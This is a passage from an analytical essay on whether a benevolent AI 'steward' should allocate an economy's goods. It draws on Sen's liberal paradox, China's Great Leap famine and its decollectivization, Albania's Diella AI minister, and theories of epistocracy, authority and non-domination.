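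Ruth may also change her mind. A perfect predictor would foresee this, but what it gives her can influence how she changes. Suppose she would grow to love pottery if she had a kiln, but would grow to love gardening and forget about pottery if she had a garden instead. The steward can correctly predict that she will be happy with whichever one it sends, but it can't use that prediction to settle who she should become. If it decides anyway, she loses her say in that.

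### Counting autonomy as part of welfare

An economist could answer that if Ruth values making her own choices, a good model of her welfare should include that. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, does something like this for the first welfare theorem, a central result in economics. In its usual form, the theorem states that under certain conditions a competitive market produces a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off.

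Perrier writes a person's welfare as

W(goods, rights, institutions),

where the rights concern what people may choose and the institutions include protections against manipulation. The theorem still holds if several conditions do. Everyone must take prices as given. Every right that matters to someone's welfare must have a price or be fixed by law. An AI that buys things for a person must share that person's aims, or a charge must correct its choices. Nobody may manipulate another person's beliefs or desires without compensation or regulation, and buyers must be able to verify what they are getting.

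The proof works by contradiction. Suppose some other arrangement would make Ruth better off and nobody worse off. Her new bundle of goods and rights must cost more than her present one, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their present one, so the new arrangement would cost more in total. But the economy already produces the most valuable output it can at present prices, so the new arrangement is impossible.

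Perrier also gives a limit on how much harm a slightly mistaken AI can do. If its estimate of Ruth's welfare is never wrong by more than d, the option it picks is at most 2d worse for her than her best one, because it may overrate its pick by d and underrate the best option by d. If d is 0.1, she loses at most 0.2. This limit applies to the worst case, while 1.54 × r describes the average.

The theorem doesn't apply to a steward's economy, because it assumes that suppliers take prices as given, and a sole supplier does not. It also compares only arrangements with the same legal rights, so an economy whose laws gave Ruth no right to start a pottery could still count as efficient. Perrier's version shows where a market might neglect people's autonomy, but somebody still has to decide which rights people should have.

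### Sen's liberal paradox

Those rights can conflict with giving people what they prefer, even when everyone prefers the same thing. Amartya Sen proved this in 1970 in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. In his example, two men, whom he calls the prude and the lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either the prude reads it, the lewd reads it, or nobody does.

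| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but he would prefer that the prude had to.

Sen asks for very little liberty, only that each man decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society must rank "nobody" above "prude". The lewd man would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so society must rank "lewd" above "nobody". Sen also asks that society rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. Both men prefer "prude" to "lewd", so society must rank "prude" above "lewd".

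Every option now has another ranked above it. Choosing "prude" violates the prude's liberty, choosing "nobody" violates the lewd man's, and choosing "lewd" goes against what both men prefer. Sen proved that no method of ranking options can satisfy both requirements for every possible set of preferences.

Perfect prediction does not remove the conflict. If each man decided for himself, the lewd would read the book and the prude would not. A steward that knew both rankings would see that both men prefer the prude reading it to that outcome. If it aimed only at satisfying preferences, it would have a reason to make the prude read a book he does not want to read, and it could cite his own ranking in support.

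Some critics answered that the two men could reach that result freely, by agreeing that the prude will read the book if the lewd does not. Sen replied that somebody would have to check that the prude was reading it, and that this checking would threaten his liberty. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights should not be part of the ranking. On his view, people first exercise their rights, which rules out some options, and any social choice is then made among those that remain.

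Another option is to ignore what people want others to do in their private lives. Ruth's father wants her to give up pottery and go back to engineering. Even if the steward knows exactly how strongly he feels, it still has to decide whether his wish should count against letting her have a kiln. That is a decision about how much freedom Ruth should have, and the steward can't settle it by collecting more data about the family's tastes.

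### The paternalist's reply, and Sugden's answer

Defenders of paternalism can point out that real choices are often poor evidence of what people want. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe a cafeteria where people take more of whatever food they see first. Since the food has to go in some order, Thaler and Sunstein recommend one that helps people choose what they would judge best for themselves, while leaving every dish available. The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013) and defends banning some things, such as cigarettes, when people's mistakes defeat their own aims.

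Some evidence supports them. The people in Ellis and Huang's experiment could not tell which AI would serve them better, and Twitter's users spent time on posts they did not say they wanted. Companies can also manipulate people's choices. People can choose only among things they can afford, so a poor family that buys the cheapest food may not prefer it. Low income is a better argument for giving people more money than for choosing their groceries, but bias and manipulation can affect rich people too.

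The economist Robert Sugden answers the argument from bias in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Suppose Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. A paternalist wants to give him whatever he would choose without the bias, but Sugden doubts that any such choice exists. Better reasoning could correct a false belief about calories, but it would not settle how much the pleasure of cake should matter to Joe. He may have no hidden, consistent preference. In that case, V in the prediction formula has no single value, and a steward that claims a correlation of 0.9 with Joe's true preferences has partly decided what those preferences are.

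Sugden thinks people have reason to want opportunities even if their preferences are inconsistent. Someone might want cake today and fruit tomorrow, and can regard both wishes as their own. On this view, a good economy lets people get whatever they turn out to want, if they are willing and able to pay for it. That standard leaves open how much each person should have to spend, so it does not settle the problem of low income.

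Sugden's answer also deals less well with manipulation, because a person can have thousands of posts to choose from and still see mostly what a company wants. Some people want fewer opportunities, like a gambler who asks a casino to turn him away. A steward could honor such a request without restricting anyone who had not made one. For Ruth, who has asked for a kiln, Sugden's view supports supplying it even if the steward correctly predicts that she will give up pottery by spring.

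## China's famine and the return to family farming

If the steward sends Ruth an apartment that doesn't suit her, she can tell it the same day, but a mistake in how it feeds a whole country could do far more harm before anyone understood the cause. China's communist government made such a mistake in the late 1950s, after taking control of nearly all the country's food. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people. Two decades later, the same government let families farm for themselves again, and harvests grew quickly.

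China's history from 1958 to 1984 helps show how a sole allocator finds out about its mistakes, and how much that depends on whether people can leave or complain. We assume the steward is competent, and China's planners were not. But they thought they were succeeding, and even a competent steward would sometimes be wrong.

### Why the most productive regions suffered most

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize rapidly, and merged farmers' collectives into huge people's communes. Villagers ate in communal kitchens. The government banned families from storing their own grain or moving away, so they had to live on what their commune gave them. Each autumn the state collected a quota of grain to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves.

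The national harvest fell from 200 million tons in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960. Lin and Yang's *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine* describes how poor weather and several bad decisions contributed. About 41 million workers left farming in 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. Local officials reported impossibly large harvests in 1958, and the government, believing that China had solved its grain problem, cut the area sown with grain by nearly 10 percent. The state also took a larger share of the harvest, 28 percent in 1959 compared with about 17 percent in the early 1950s, according to Lyu's *The Evolution of Intersectoral Financial Relations between Industry and Agriculture* (2026).

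Yet Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the countryside as a whole still had enough to eat. After the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas kept about 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that an average of 804 would have prevented mass starvation, given the many children and old people in the population. Some places must therefore have had far less than the average. Death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, but only in the famine years.

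Officials falsified harvest figures at the time, so the researchers also estimated each province's harvest from its weather, land and rural population. They then used the 1990 census to check the pattern by county, and found that counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer surviving residents born around the time of the famine.

Their explanation is that the government fixed each region's quota before the harvest. It tried to take all the grain a region would grow beyond what its people needed, and it predicted the harvest from figures usually at least two years old. Suppose two farming regions each need 100 tons of grain, and both harvest 20 percent less than the government expected.

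| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 160 | 96 |
| Left to eat | 60 | 76 |

The regions grow 256 tons between them and need only 200, but people go hungry in both, and the better farmland ends up with less food. If E is the expected harvest and s is the fraction that fails, a region keeps

(1 − s)E − (E − 100) = 100 − sE.

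The more a region was expected to grow, the less it had left after a bad year. If the government had waited for the harvest and taken only 56 tons, both regions could have eaten normally. The cities would then have received 56 tons instead of 120, but China could have fed them with the grain it was still exporting and with its reserves, from which it eventually released 30 million tons.

Meng and colleagues tested this explanation by estimating how far each province's harvest fell short of what the government probably expected. They found that deaths rose with the shortfall, and they attributed 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths to the quota system. The estimate is rough because they had to reconstruct the government's expectations from earlier harvests. By this estimate, most of the deaths had other causes, such as the zeal of local leaders and the state's decision to give priority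 to feeding cities.

The quotas were rigid partly because the government lacked information. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, and a political purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians. Rigid quotas also served to discourage false reports. Local leaders sometimes reported too little grain so they could keep some, and sometimes too much to win promotion, but they had less reason to lie if their reports could not change the quota.

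An AI steward could probably avoid this mistake. It could measure crops from satellites every day and change a quota within hours, and its machines would have no careers to advance. It is harder to say how it would handle a warning that its whole approach was wrong. In July 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, told other leaders that he was worried about famine. Many of them did not believe that harvests had fallen. They argued that if people were going hungry, it was because officials had not enforced the collective system strictly enough. Mao dismissed Peng, and the state collected its quotas that autumn. Better data would have helped, but these leaders could explain bad news without questioning their policy.

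### What the right to leave may have done

Peng tried what Albert Hirschman called "voice", which means objecting to a policy in the hope of changing it. Ordinary farmers had lost the alternative, "exit", in the autumn of 1958, when the government ended their right to withdraw from collectives. The economist Justin Lin thinks this loss explains why farming became so unproductive.

A supervisor can't easily tell from the harvest who weeded carefully, so a collective needs its members to work hard without much supervision. In *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961*, Lin (1990) argues that they will do so only if they expect to keep working together and can leave if others stop trying. Suppose each member earns 10 a year when everyone works hard, and 7 farming alone. One member could enjoy 12 for a year by slacking while the others worked, but if they then left, she would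 earn 7 a year from then on. She would gain 2 once and lose 3 every year afterward, so she works.

If nobody can leave, the other members can't carry out that threat. Lin describes this as a repeated game becoming a one-time game. Each member then does best by slacking, whatever the others do, so everyone might end up earning 5. This account fits the productivity data fairly well, since productivity dropped suddenly in 1959 and stayed low until the government began to break up the communes around 1978.

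The argument set off a long dispute. W. Bentley MacLeod replied that leaving must make a member worse off, because otherwise she could slack for a year and then quit. In the example, if she could join another collective and earn 10 again, she would lose nothing by slacking. It is also unclear why compulsory membership should turn farming into a one-time game, since villagers who can't leave still have to work with one another every year and could punish a slacker by slacking too. *Transaction costs and peasants' choice of institutions* (1993) questions whether the right to leave had stopped people from relying on others' work even before 1958.

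Li (2011), in *Efficiency of Agriculture Collectivization*, rejects Lin's conclusion and blames the state's control of prices and planting. If extra grain earned farmers little, they had little reason to work harder. This would also explain why productivity stayed low for twenty years, because the controls lasted as long as the ban on leaving the collectives. That overlap makes it hard to separate the two explanations using national figures.

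In their later article, Lin and Yang defend Lin's exit argument, but only as an explanation for the fall in production. They treat the famine separately because deaths also depended on who received the food. The famine ended while farmers were still unable to leave, so losing the right to leave cannot have been enough to cause it.

Exit can matter even if Lin is wrong about farm work, because people who leave show how well the alternative works. But Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that exit does not always improve the organization people leave. His example was Nigeria's state railways, which kept performing badly as they lost business to trucks. The customers most likely to complain had left, and the managers could count on public money to cover their losses.

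Losing people would harm a steward even less than it harmed those railways, because the steward would not need their money or their work. It could also make voice easier than any government has, by reading every complaint immediately. But the steward would decide what each complaint meant. If Ruth says that life under the steward is stifling, it may conclude that she needs a holiday. If the Hales leave to farm on their own and do well, however, their neighbors can see that for themselves.

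### How family farming spread

In late 1978, eighteen farmers in Xiaogang, a poor village in Anhui province, secretly agreed to divide their collective's land among their households. Each household would deliver its share of the state's quota and keep whatever else it grew. The farmers also promised to raise the children of anyone who went to prison for the agreement.

The county's party secretary investigated in April 1979 but took no action, according to The World of Chinese's *The Xiaogang Experiment*. Yan, one of the farmers, told Sixth Tone that the police questioned him the following winter and released him the same day. In early 1980 Wan Li, the head of the party in Anhui, visited the village and praised what the farmers had done. Thousands of people visited after him, and Yan remembers that most came to criticize and that some called the farmers capitalists and counterrevolutionaries.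 Later that year Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, said there was no need to worry that household farming would harm the collective economy.

*Why China Succeeds* (Xia 2026) reports that most of Anhui, Sichuan and Guizhou had adopted household farming by the end of 1980, while other provinces waited until the central government endorsed it in 1982. Official accounts credit farmers with the change. Made in China Journal reports that the first moves did come from hungry hamlets in Anhui and Guizhou, but that many villagers elsewhere said officials had told them to break up their collectives. Most were glad to do it, but family farming still reached much of China as the communes had, by instruction from above.

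Farm output grew by about 7.7 percent a year from 1978 to 1984, compared with 2.9 percent from 1952 to 1978. *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (Lin, 1992), which uses data from each province, attributes about half of the growth from 1978 to 1984 to the end of collective farming. The state also paid more for grain, which led farmers to use more inputs, such as fertilizer. Researchers who also counted improvements from agricultural research, such as better seeds, concluded that earlier studies had overstated the reforms' effect, though they still found it significant.

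The government took twenty years to find this improvement, though it could have learned of it much sooner. In 1961, during the famine, Anhui's leaders let households farm their own assigned plots, but Mao had the practice stopped the next year. After that, the government had few family farms to compare with the communes. If every village loses a fifth of its potential harvest to the same bad rule, nobody can discover the loss by comparing villages.

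### Why rivals reveal mistakes

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that because people are fallible, they should be free to try different "experiments of living" and find out in practice which ways of life are worth having. He was thinking more of personal life than economics, but the Xiaogang farmers ran a similar experiment with their fields.

The philosopher Karl Popper applied a similar idea to government in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He recommended changing one institution at a time, so that people could compare the result with their expectations and undo the change if it failed. A government that remakes a whole society at once can't tell which change caused which result. The Great Leap Forward supports this view, since economists still disagree about how much damage came from the ban on leaving, the controls on farming and the diversion of workers to steel.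 Popper also thought that a benevolent dictator would struggle to learn whether his policies were working as intended, because people seldom criticize an authority that discourages criticism. He valued elections partly because they let people remove a failing government without violence, and that ability could still matter in the far future.

Hayek added in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, that holding a race would make no sense if everyone already knew who would win. Competition between firms likewise makes sense because nobody knows in advance which products people will want or which methods will be cheapest. A planner who allows only the method that looks best never learns what the others would have achieved.

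These arguments don't require most people to choose the alternative. Land for five hundred households would not let everyone in a country leave the system, but it could still show them that another way of living worked. Xiaogang had fewer households than that. But people do have to be able to see the alternative and act on what they learn, and in China they needed permission from Wan Li and Deng.

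Bad alternatives can also harm the people who live under them. And rivals may all make the same mistake. For centuries, almost all competing states denied women the vote, and their rivalry did little to expose the injustice.

### An allocator that runs its own trials

A sole authority can test its own policies without waiting for rivals to correct it. China's government has done this on a very large scale, using a method that the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials try out a policy, and the central government decides which results to spread nationwide. In *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009), Heilmann attributes China's adaptability to its unusual combination of widespread trials and long-term priorities. For example, the government tested market reforms in Shenzhen before extending many of them elsewhere, and it ran local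 trials of carbon trading from 2011 to 2013.

The return to family farming is a serious challenge to Mill, Popper and Hayek. A one-party state with no domestic rivals replaced much of a failing economic system, partly by comparing results from different places.

An AI steward could run many more trials and learn more from each. Suppose it gives a new rule to one group of n households and keeps the old rule for another group of the same size, and suppose it measures well-being in standard deviations. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance difference between the groups, is

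√(2/n).

With 100 households in each group, the standard error is 0.14, and the trial will usually detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. With 20,000 in each, the standard error is 0.01, and the steward could detect an effect of about 0.03. A family would not notice an effect that small, but it might be well worth having for millions of people. The steward could also stop a bad trial early and compensate the households in it, whereas competing firms and countries rarely compensate people harmed by their mistakes.

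A benevolent AI could also avoid several faults in China's policy trials. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 633 experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. More than 80 percent took place in areas that were better off than those left out. Political ties influenced which places ministers chose, and ambitious local politicians had their own reasons to take part. During a trial, local governments spent almost 5 percent more on the policy area being tested, but did not repeat this effort when the policy became national.

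The central government did not fully allow for these advantages. A policy was more likely to become national if its trial area received unexpected money from land sales, although the money was unrelated to how good the policy was. Once a policy went national, places that resembled the trial areas benefited more from it. A steward could choose its trial sites at random and give each one only the resources it could give everyone. On this evidence, it should be much better at learning than the government Heilmann describes, and perhaps better than democracies, which test relatively few of their policies in this way.

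### Who chooses the trials and grades them

The steward still decides which ideas to test and what counts as success. Random selection and large samples protect it from being misled by luck or ambitious officials, but they can't correct a mistake in how it defines success.

Suppose the steward scores arrangements by people's health and reported contentment. Delivering everything to the Hales scores 80. Giving households land and tools to manage for themselves scores 75, because some make poor decisions. Suppose running their own affairs is worth another 10 to people, which the steward's score leaves out. The second arrangement is then better, by 85 to 80. A trial with a million households would measure the 80 and the 75 precisely, and would make the steward more confident in the wrong choice.

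China's reforms show that whether an experiment counts as a success depends on who judges it and by what standard. Xiaogang was a success if judged by its harvest, but a failure by the standard of the visitors who called its farmers capitalists, however much grain it grew. Anhui's 1961 experiment with household farming ended because Mao judged it by whether it was socialist. China accepted much the same idea after Mao died in 1976, mainly because the leaders who took over cared more about output.

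Heilmann's own findings also support this concern. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, he finds that trials worked well in areas where political elites could benefit from new private businesses. They largely failed to provide social goods, which he thinks would have required active supervision by society and strict enforcement by the central government. China's leaders also never ran a trial in which another party could replace them. They can also make local officials more cautious, and *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023) examines how local experimentation has changed under Xi Jinping.

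A benevolent steward would not protect a party or its friends, and it could look for flaws in its own standard by asking people what its scores leave out, or by having several groups of citizens grade the same trial. This would catch many omissions, including the one in the example if enough people mentioned that they wanted to run their own affairs. But when the groups disagreed, as Ruth and her father do about what makes a good life, the steward would need another standard to decide between them, and its trials would not show whether that standard was wrong.

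The steward could instead run districts under different rules and let households move between them. Where people chose to live would show which districts they preferred. This is a much better test because the steward doesn't need to know why people prefer one place to another. But the steward would still decide which districts exist and how much each receives. It might close a district that few people chose, even if life there suited those few better than anything else could, and it might never open one that it expected to fail.

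Independent rivals can also judge by bad standards. A firm may win customers by manipulating them, and a country may outlast its neighbors because it has a larger army. But when there are several judges, an arrangement can survive even if a powerful one thinks it a mistake. A society could keep some of that advantage by setting aside land and machines that the steward could not withdraw, so that people could try things it disapproved of. Ruth's pottery would be an experiment in Mill's sense only if she could get clay even when the steward was sure she was wasting it.

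## Albania's AI minister and the case for rule by the most competent

If the steward is sure, and right, that Ruth is wasting clay, letting her have any may seem odd. Passengers let the pilot fly the plane because the pilot knows how, and a steward would know more than anyone about what to produce and who needs it. Philosophers call rule by the most knowledgeable "epistocracy". Plato defended a version of it in the *Republic* by comparing a state to a ship, which needs a trained navigator more than it needs a crew that argues over who should steer.

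In September 2025 Albania's government presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. This looked like a machine version of epistocracy, or rule by the most competent. Diella is little evidence of how well an AI would allocate, because nobody has shown that it allocates anything. But the dispute over it raises the question of whether being better at a job gives anyone the right to do it, and that question also applies to a far more capable system.

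### What Diella decides

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama promised that it would oversee all public contracts, that nobody could bribe or intimidate it, and that tenders, in which companies bid for these contracts, would be "100 percent free from corruption".

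The legal arrangement was much more modest. President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing Rama also made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister. Three days later Begaj approved a cabinet of 16 people that did not include Diella, the German broadcaster DW reported. When Diella's avatar first addressed parliament, it used part of Rama's speaking time, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

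Nearly a year later, Diella's work on tenders was still only a plan. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that Rama said Diella would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate bids. The government had promised that auditors could check Diella's decisions, but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW there was no public evidence that the chatbot had become an autonomous decision-maker. Diella nonetheless won an innovation award at a summit in Dubai in February 2026, and Rama promoted it at the United Nations that September, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

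Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone by August, and the investigation was still open in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The tenders did not include Diella's development. Still, even if nobody can bribe the software, dishonest people can corrupt its decisions by choosing its data and instructions, and in Albania the people who chose them worked for an agency whose leaders now face corruption charges.

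### Who answers for it

Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two decrees that concerned Diella, the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* describes a broader worry behind the case, that a machine cannot take responsibility for its choices. The party's parliamentary leader also dismissed Diella as propaganda, which is hard to reconcile with the other complaints because they assume that Diella has real power.

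The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026. The judges held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). But they found that none of the three grounds they considered allowed them to review the decrees. The court can review general rules, but these provisions affected only Rama. It can settle disputes between branches of government, but the lawmakers were not a party to one. It can check whether an official was eligible for office, but Diella is not an official.

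The court published its full reasoning on November 9. It described Diella as a platform for processing tender data, with no legal capacity or rights of its own, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two dissenting judges would have struck the provisions down, but the decrees remain in force, and Rama answers for whatever Diella does.

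The judges did not decide how far an official may rely on an AI. Under their principle, the power to award a contract stays with whoever holds it by law. But an official could sign everything the software recommends, and the court would still regard the software as a tool.

Suppose Diella someday does everything Rama promised. A corrupt official would have paid €13 million for a road, and Diella picks an equally good bid of €10 million. Few people would object to saving €3 million. But human officials had already decided to build the road and to prefer the cheaper of two equal bids. Someone who wanted a clinic instead could complain to those officials and vote against them. A steward would also choose between the road and the clinic, so it would need a much stronger claim to authority than Diella does.

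### The argument from competence

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund breaks the case for epistocracy into three premises. Applied to the steward, they are roughly these:

1. Some allocations are better than others, whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. The steward knows better than anyone else which ones they are.
3. Whoever knows better should therefore have the authority to decide.

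The best-known modern defense of epistocracy is Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016). Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignore the evidence and convict a defendant on a whim, they wrong the defendant, who has a right to a competent decision. Brennan thinks voters who know almost nothing about politics wrong their fellow citizens in the same way, because everyone has to live with the result. The remedies he considers include extra votes for people who pass a test and "government by simulated oracle," in which officials survey people's preferences and political knowledge, then estimate statistically what the public would want if it were well informed. A steward that relied on modeled welfare would use similar estimates to allocate groceries and apartments.

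Brennan argues that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling. This is weaker than claiming that competence entitles them to rule, so he does not rely on the third premise. His jury argument would count against planners who caused a famine, but it would not favor a steward over a reasonably competent parliament that took the steward's advice. To favor the steward, he must also appeal to another of his views, that we should judge political systems by their results and use whichever works best.

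Many replies to epistocracy deny the second premise. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of people has the knowledge and virtue that good guardians would need. Others argue that a crowd can know more than an expert. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each voter is right only 49 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 98 percent of the time. Hélène Landemore makes a related case for democracy, arguing that groups with diverse ways of thinking outperform individual experts.

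None of these replies works against a steward assumed to be competent and benevolent. It would have the qualities that Dahl could not find in people. If it were right 99.9 percent of the time, it would also be right more often than Condorcet's majority. Rost (2026) adds in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Landemore's argument depends on everyone involved having broadly the same kind of mind, so it may not extend to an AI. Anyone who still objects to the steward's rule has to reject the third premise.

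### Being right and being in charge

Estlund does reject it. He accepts that some people know better, but he thinks it is a fallacy to infer that they should be in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know exactly what Tom should eat, and Tom would be wise to listen to her, but that does not entitle her to lock his fridge.

Estlund also argues that nobody may legitimately rule others unless the justification is acceptable to all qualified points of view. He never fully defines "qualified," but he means to exclude views that are crazy or vicious, not those that are merely mistaken. A church might be correct about God and still have no right to govern on that basis, because qualified people can reject its doctrine. Estlund thinks claims about who is politically wise fail for the same reason. He thinks democracy does better because people can defend it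 as more reliable than chance without agreeing on who is wise.

This argument depends on disagreement about who the experts are, so it would probably fail for some decisions if nobody disputed the steward's competence. After twenty years of accurate forecasts, the Hales and their neighbors might all agree that the steward knows best how much current the power lines can carry. But good forecasts would not settle Ruth's disagreement with her father about pottery. Estlund's objection therefore still applies when an allocation depends on a contested view of what is good, as many of a steward's decisions would.

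Estlund also offers an argument that the steward's defenders could use. He imagines a plane crash after which a flight attendant orders a passenger, Joe, to help with the injured. Joe has not agreed to obey her, but it would be wrong of him to refuse, so Estlund concludes that he cannot escape her authority by refusing. If electricity were so scarce that hospitals were closing, and only the steward could keep them open, the Hales might likewise be wrong to reject its orders. This argument needs an emergency, though, so abundance would weaken it.

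Thomas Christiano objects to epistocracy for a different reason. He thinks institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can see, as an equal vote does. He calls this public equality. Everyone is fallible and inclined to favor their own interests and the way of life they know, so people have good reason not to accept someone else's private assurance that their interests count equally.

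Suppose the steward refuses Ruth a kiln and sends her neighbor a boat. It may have weighed their interests fairly, but Ruth has no way to check, and Christiano would count that as a loss even if she is no worse off materially. The steward could partly satisfy him by giving every adult the same number of credits, which anyone can verify. But credits don't settle how to use shared land or what to invest in, and Christiano wants everyone to have an equal say in those decisions. His worry about bias is weaker here because we assume the steward has no interests of its own, but its decisions about land would still favor some ways of life over others.

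### When should people defer?

Joseph Raz's account of authority looks more favorable to the steward. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that an authority's job is to serve the people it directs. It has authority over someone if that person would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its instructions than by relying on their own judgment.

Suppose, for example, that Ruth's father would choose the right dose of a drug 70% of the time on his own, and the steward would choose it 99% of the time. If he follows the steward's instructions only when he agrees with them, he will still make his own mistakes. Raz concludes that the father, even without understanding the pharmacology, should let the instruction replace his own weighing of the reasons rather than treat it as one more opinion.

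But Raz's account falls far short of giving the steward final say over a whole economy, because authority on his account varies by person and subject. He points out that an expert pharmacologist may not be bound by the government's judgment about the safety of drugs, though most people are. Similarly, the steward might have authority over the father's medicines, none over a potter's choice of glaze, and a great deal over the electricity grid, where people need one common plan even if several plans would be equally good.

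Raz later added the condition that deferring must matter more than deciding for oneself. Ruth may have good reason to choose her own career even if the steward would choose a slightly better one for her. Under this condition, the steward would lack legitimate authority over much of what it would have to decide about her kiln.

People must also be able to tell whether the authority is serving them well. Ruth's father knows whether he can walk after his hip operation, but it is harder to know whether the country saved the right amount for the next thirty years, because nobody has lived through the alternative. Rost thinks a far more capable AI would make this harder still. Its decisions would change so much that people could not tell what would have happened without them, and it could foresee and influence the measures people used to judge it. Independent districts like those Mill's argument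 recommends would help with the first problem by giving people something to compare.

Raz's argument gives Ruth a reason to do what the steward recommends, so she may be making a mistake if she ignores it and buys clay anyway. But it takes a separate argument to show that the steward is entitled to prevent that mistake by being her only source of clay.

### The kind master

Estlund, Christiano and Raz ask when someone has a right to rule. Philip Pettit's objection is about what it is like to live under a ruler nobody can check. A slave with a kind master can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Hamilton recounts another of Pettit's examples, in which a wife or husband keeps praising a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst. The partner may not shout for years, but the constant praise shows how much control the partner has.

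Pettit supports this with an argument against Isaiah Berlin. Berlin agreed that a prisoner does not become free by losing the wish to leave, which changes only what he wants. Pettit thinks the prisoner does not become free by charming the guard either, because he still depends on the guard's goodwill. If freedom meant only that interference was unlikely, successful flattery would make people free.

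A competent steward would not be swayed by flattery or lose its temper, so the Hales would have less reason to watch their words than the slave or the frightened spouse. Pettit would reply that the Hales' options still depend entirely on what the steward decides to allow.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who think unchecked power reduces freedom only by making interference more likely, can explain much of the slave's unfreedom without Pettit's theory. They look at which actions a person can perform together. A slave with a cruel master may be able to insult him or get through the day unhurt, but not both. The slave therefore lacks some freedom as non-interference even on days when he stays silent and the master does nothing. If the steward never punishes criticism, Ruth can criticize the steward in the morning and still collect her clay in the afternoon.

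Suppose, using invented figures, that in a market with many suppliers Ruth has a 3 percent chance each year of losing her pottery to a creditor, a landlord or a thief. Under the steward, she has a 0.1 percent chance each year of losing it because the steward turns against her. Over fifty years, her chance of losing it at least once is about 78 percent in the market (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) and about 5 percent under the steward (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). She is probably much freer under the steward by Carter and Kramer's standard, but less free by Pettit's unless somebody can stop the steward.

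Even someone who cares only about probabilities should hesitate over the 5 percent. Potters in a market mostly fail one at a time, and those who keep their jobs and property can help the others. If the steward turned against people, everyone might lose everything in the same year. That chance could also rise if somebody changed the steward's instructions.

Niko Kolodny objects that non-domination is impossible, because some group could always combine against any given person. If a court can overrule the steward, the judges and the technicians who carry out their orders could combine against Ruth. If voters can dismiss the judges, a majority of voters could combine against her. Each new check adds another group that could do the same.

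Kolodny raises a serious objection to treating non-domination as all or nothing, but it weakens the case against the steward less than the case against most of Pettit's targets. Millions of voters would have to organize before they could take Ruth's clay, and some of them would probably refuse, whereas the steward could take it at once, acting alone. People who agree with Kolodny can still prefer arrangements in which interference requires the cooperation of many people who might refuse.

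In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that people object to being another person's inferior. This could support the case for the steward, since a machine that ruled everybody alike would not place any citizen above another. Albania shows why that is hard to arrange. The decree placed Diella under one man, so any power it gained would have added to his.

### What central banks can teach

Democracies already give large powers to unelected experts. Many let an independent central bank set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election and leave the inflation for later. Defenders of an AI steward could present it as a larger version of the same arrangement.

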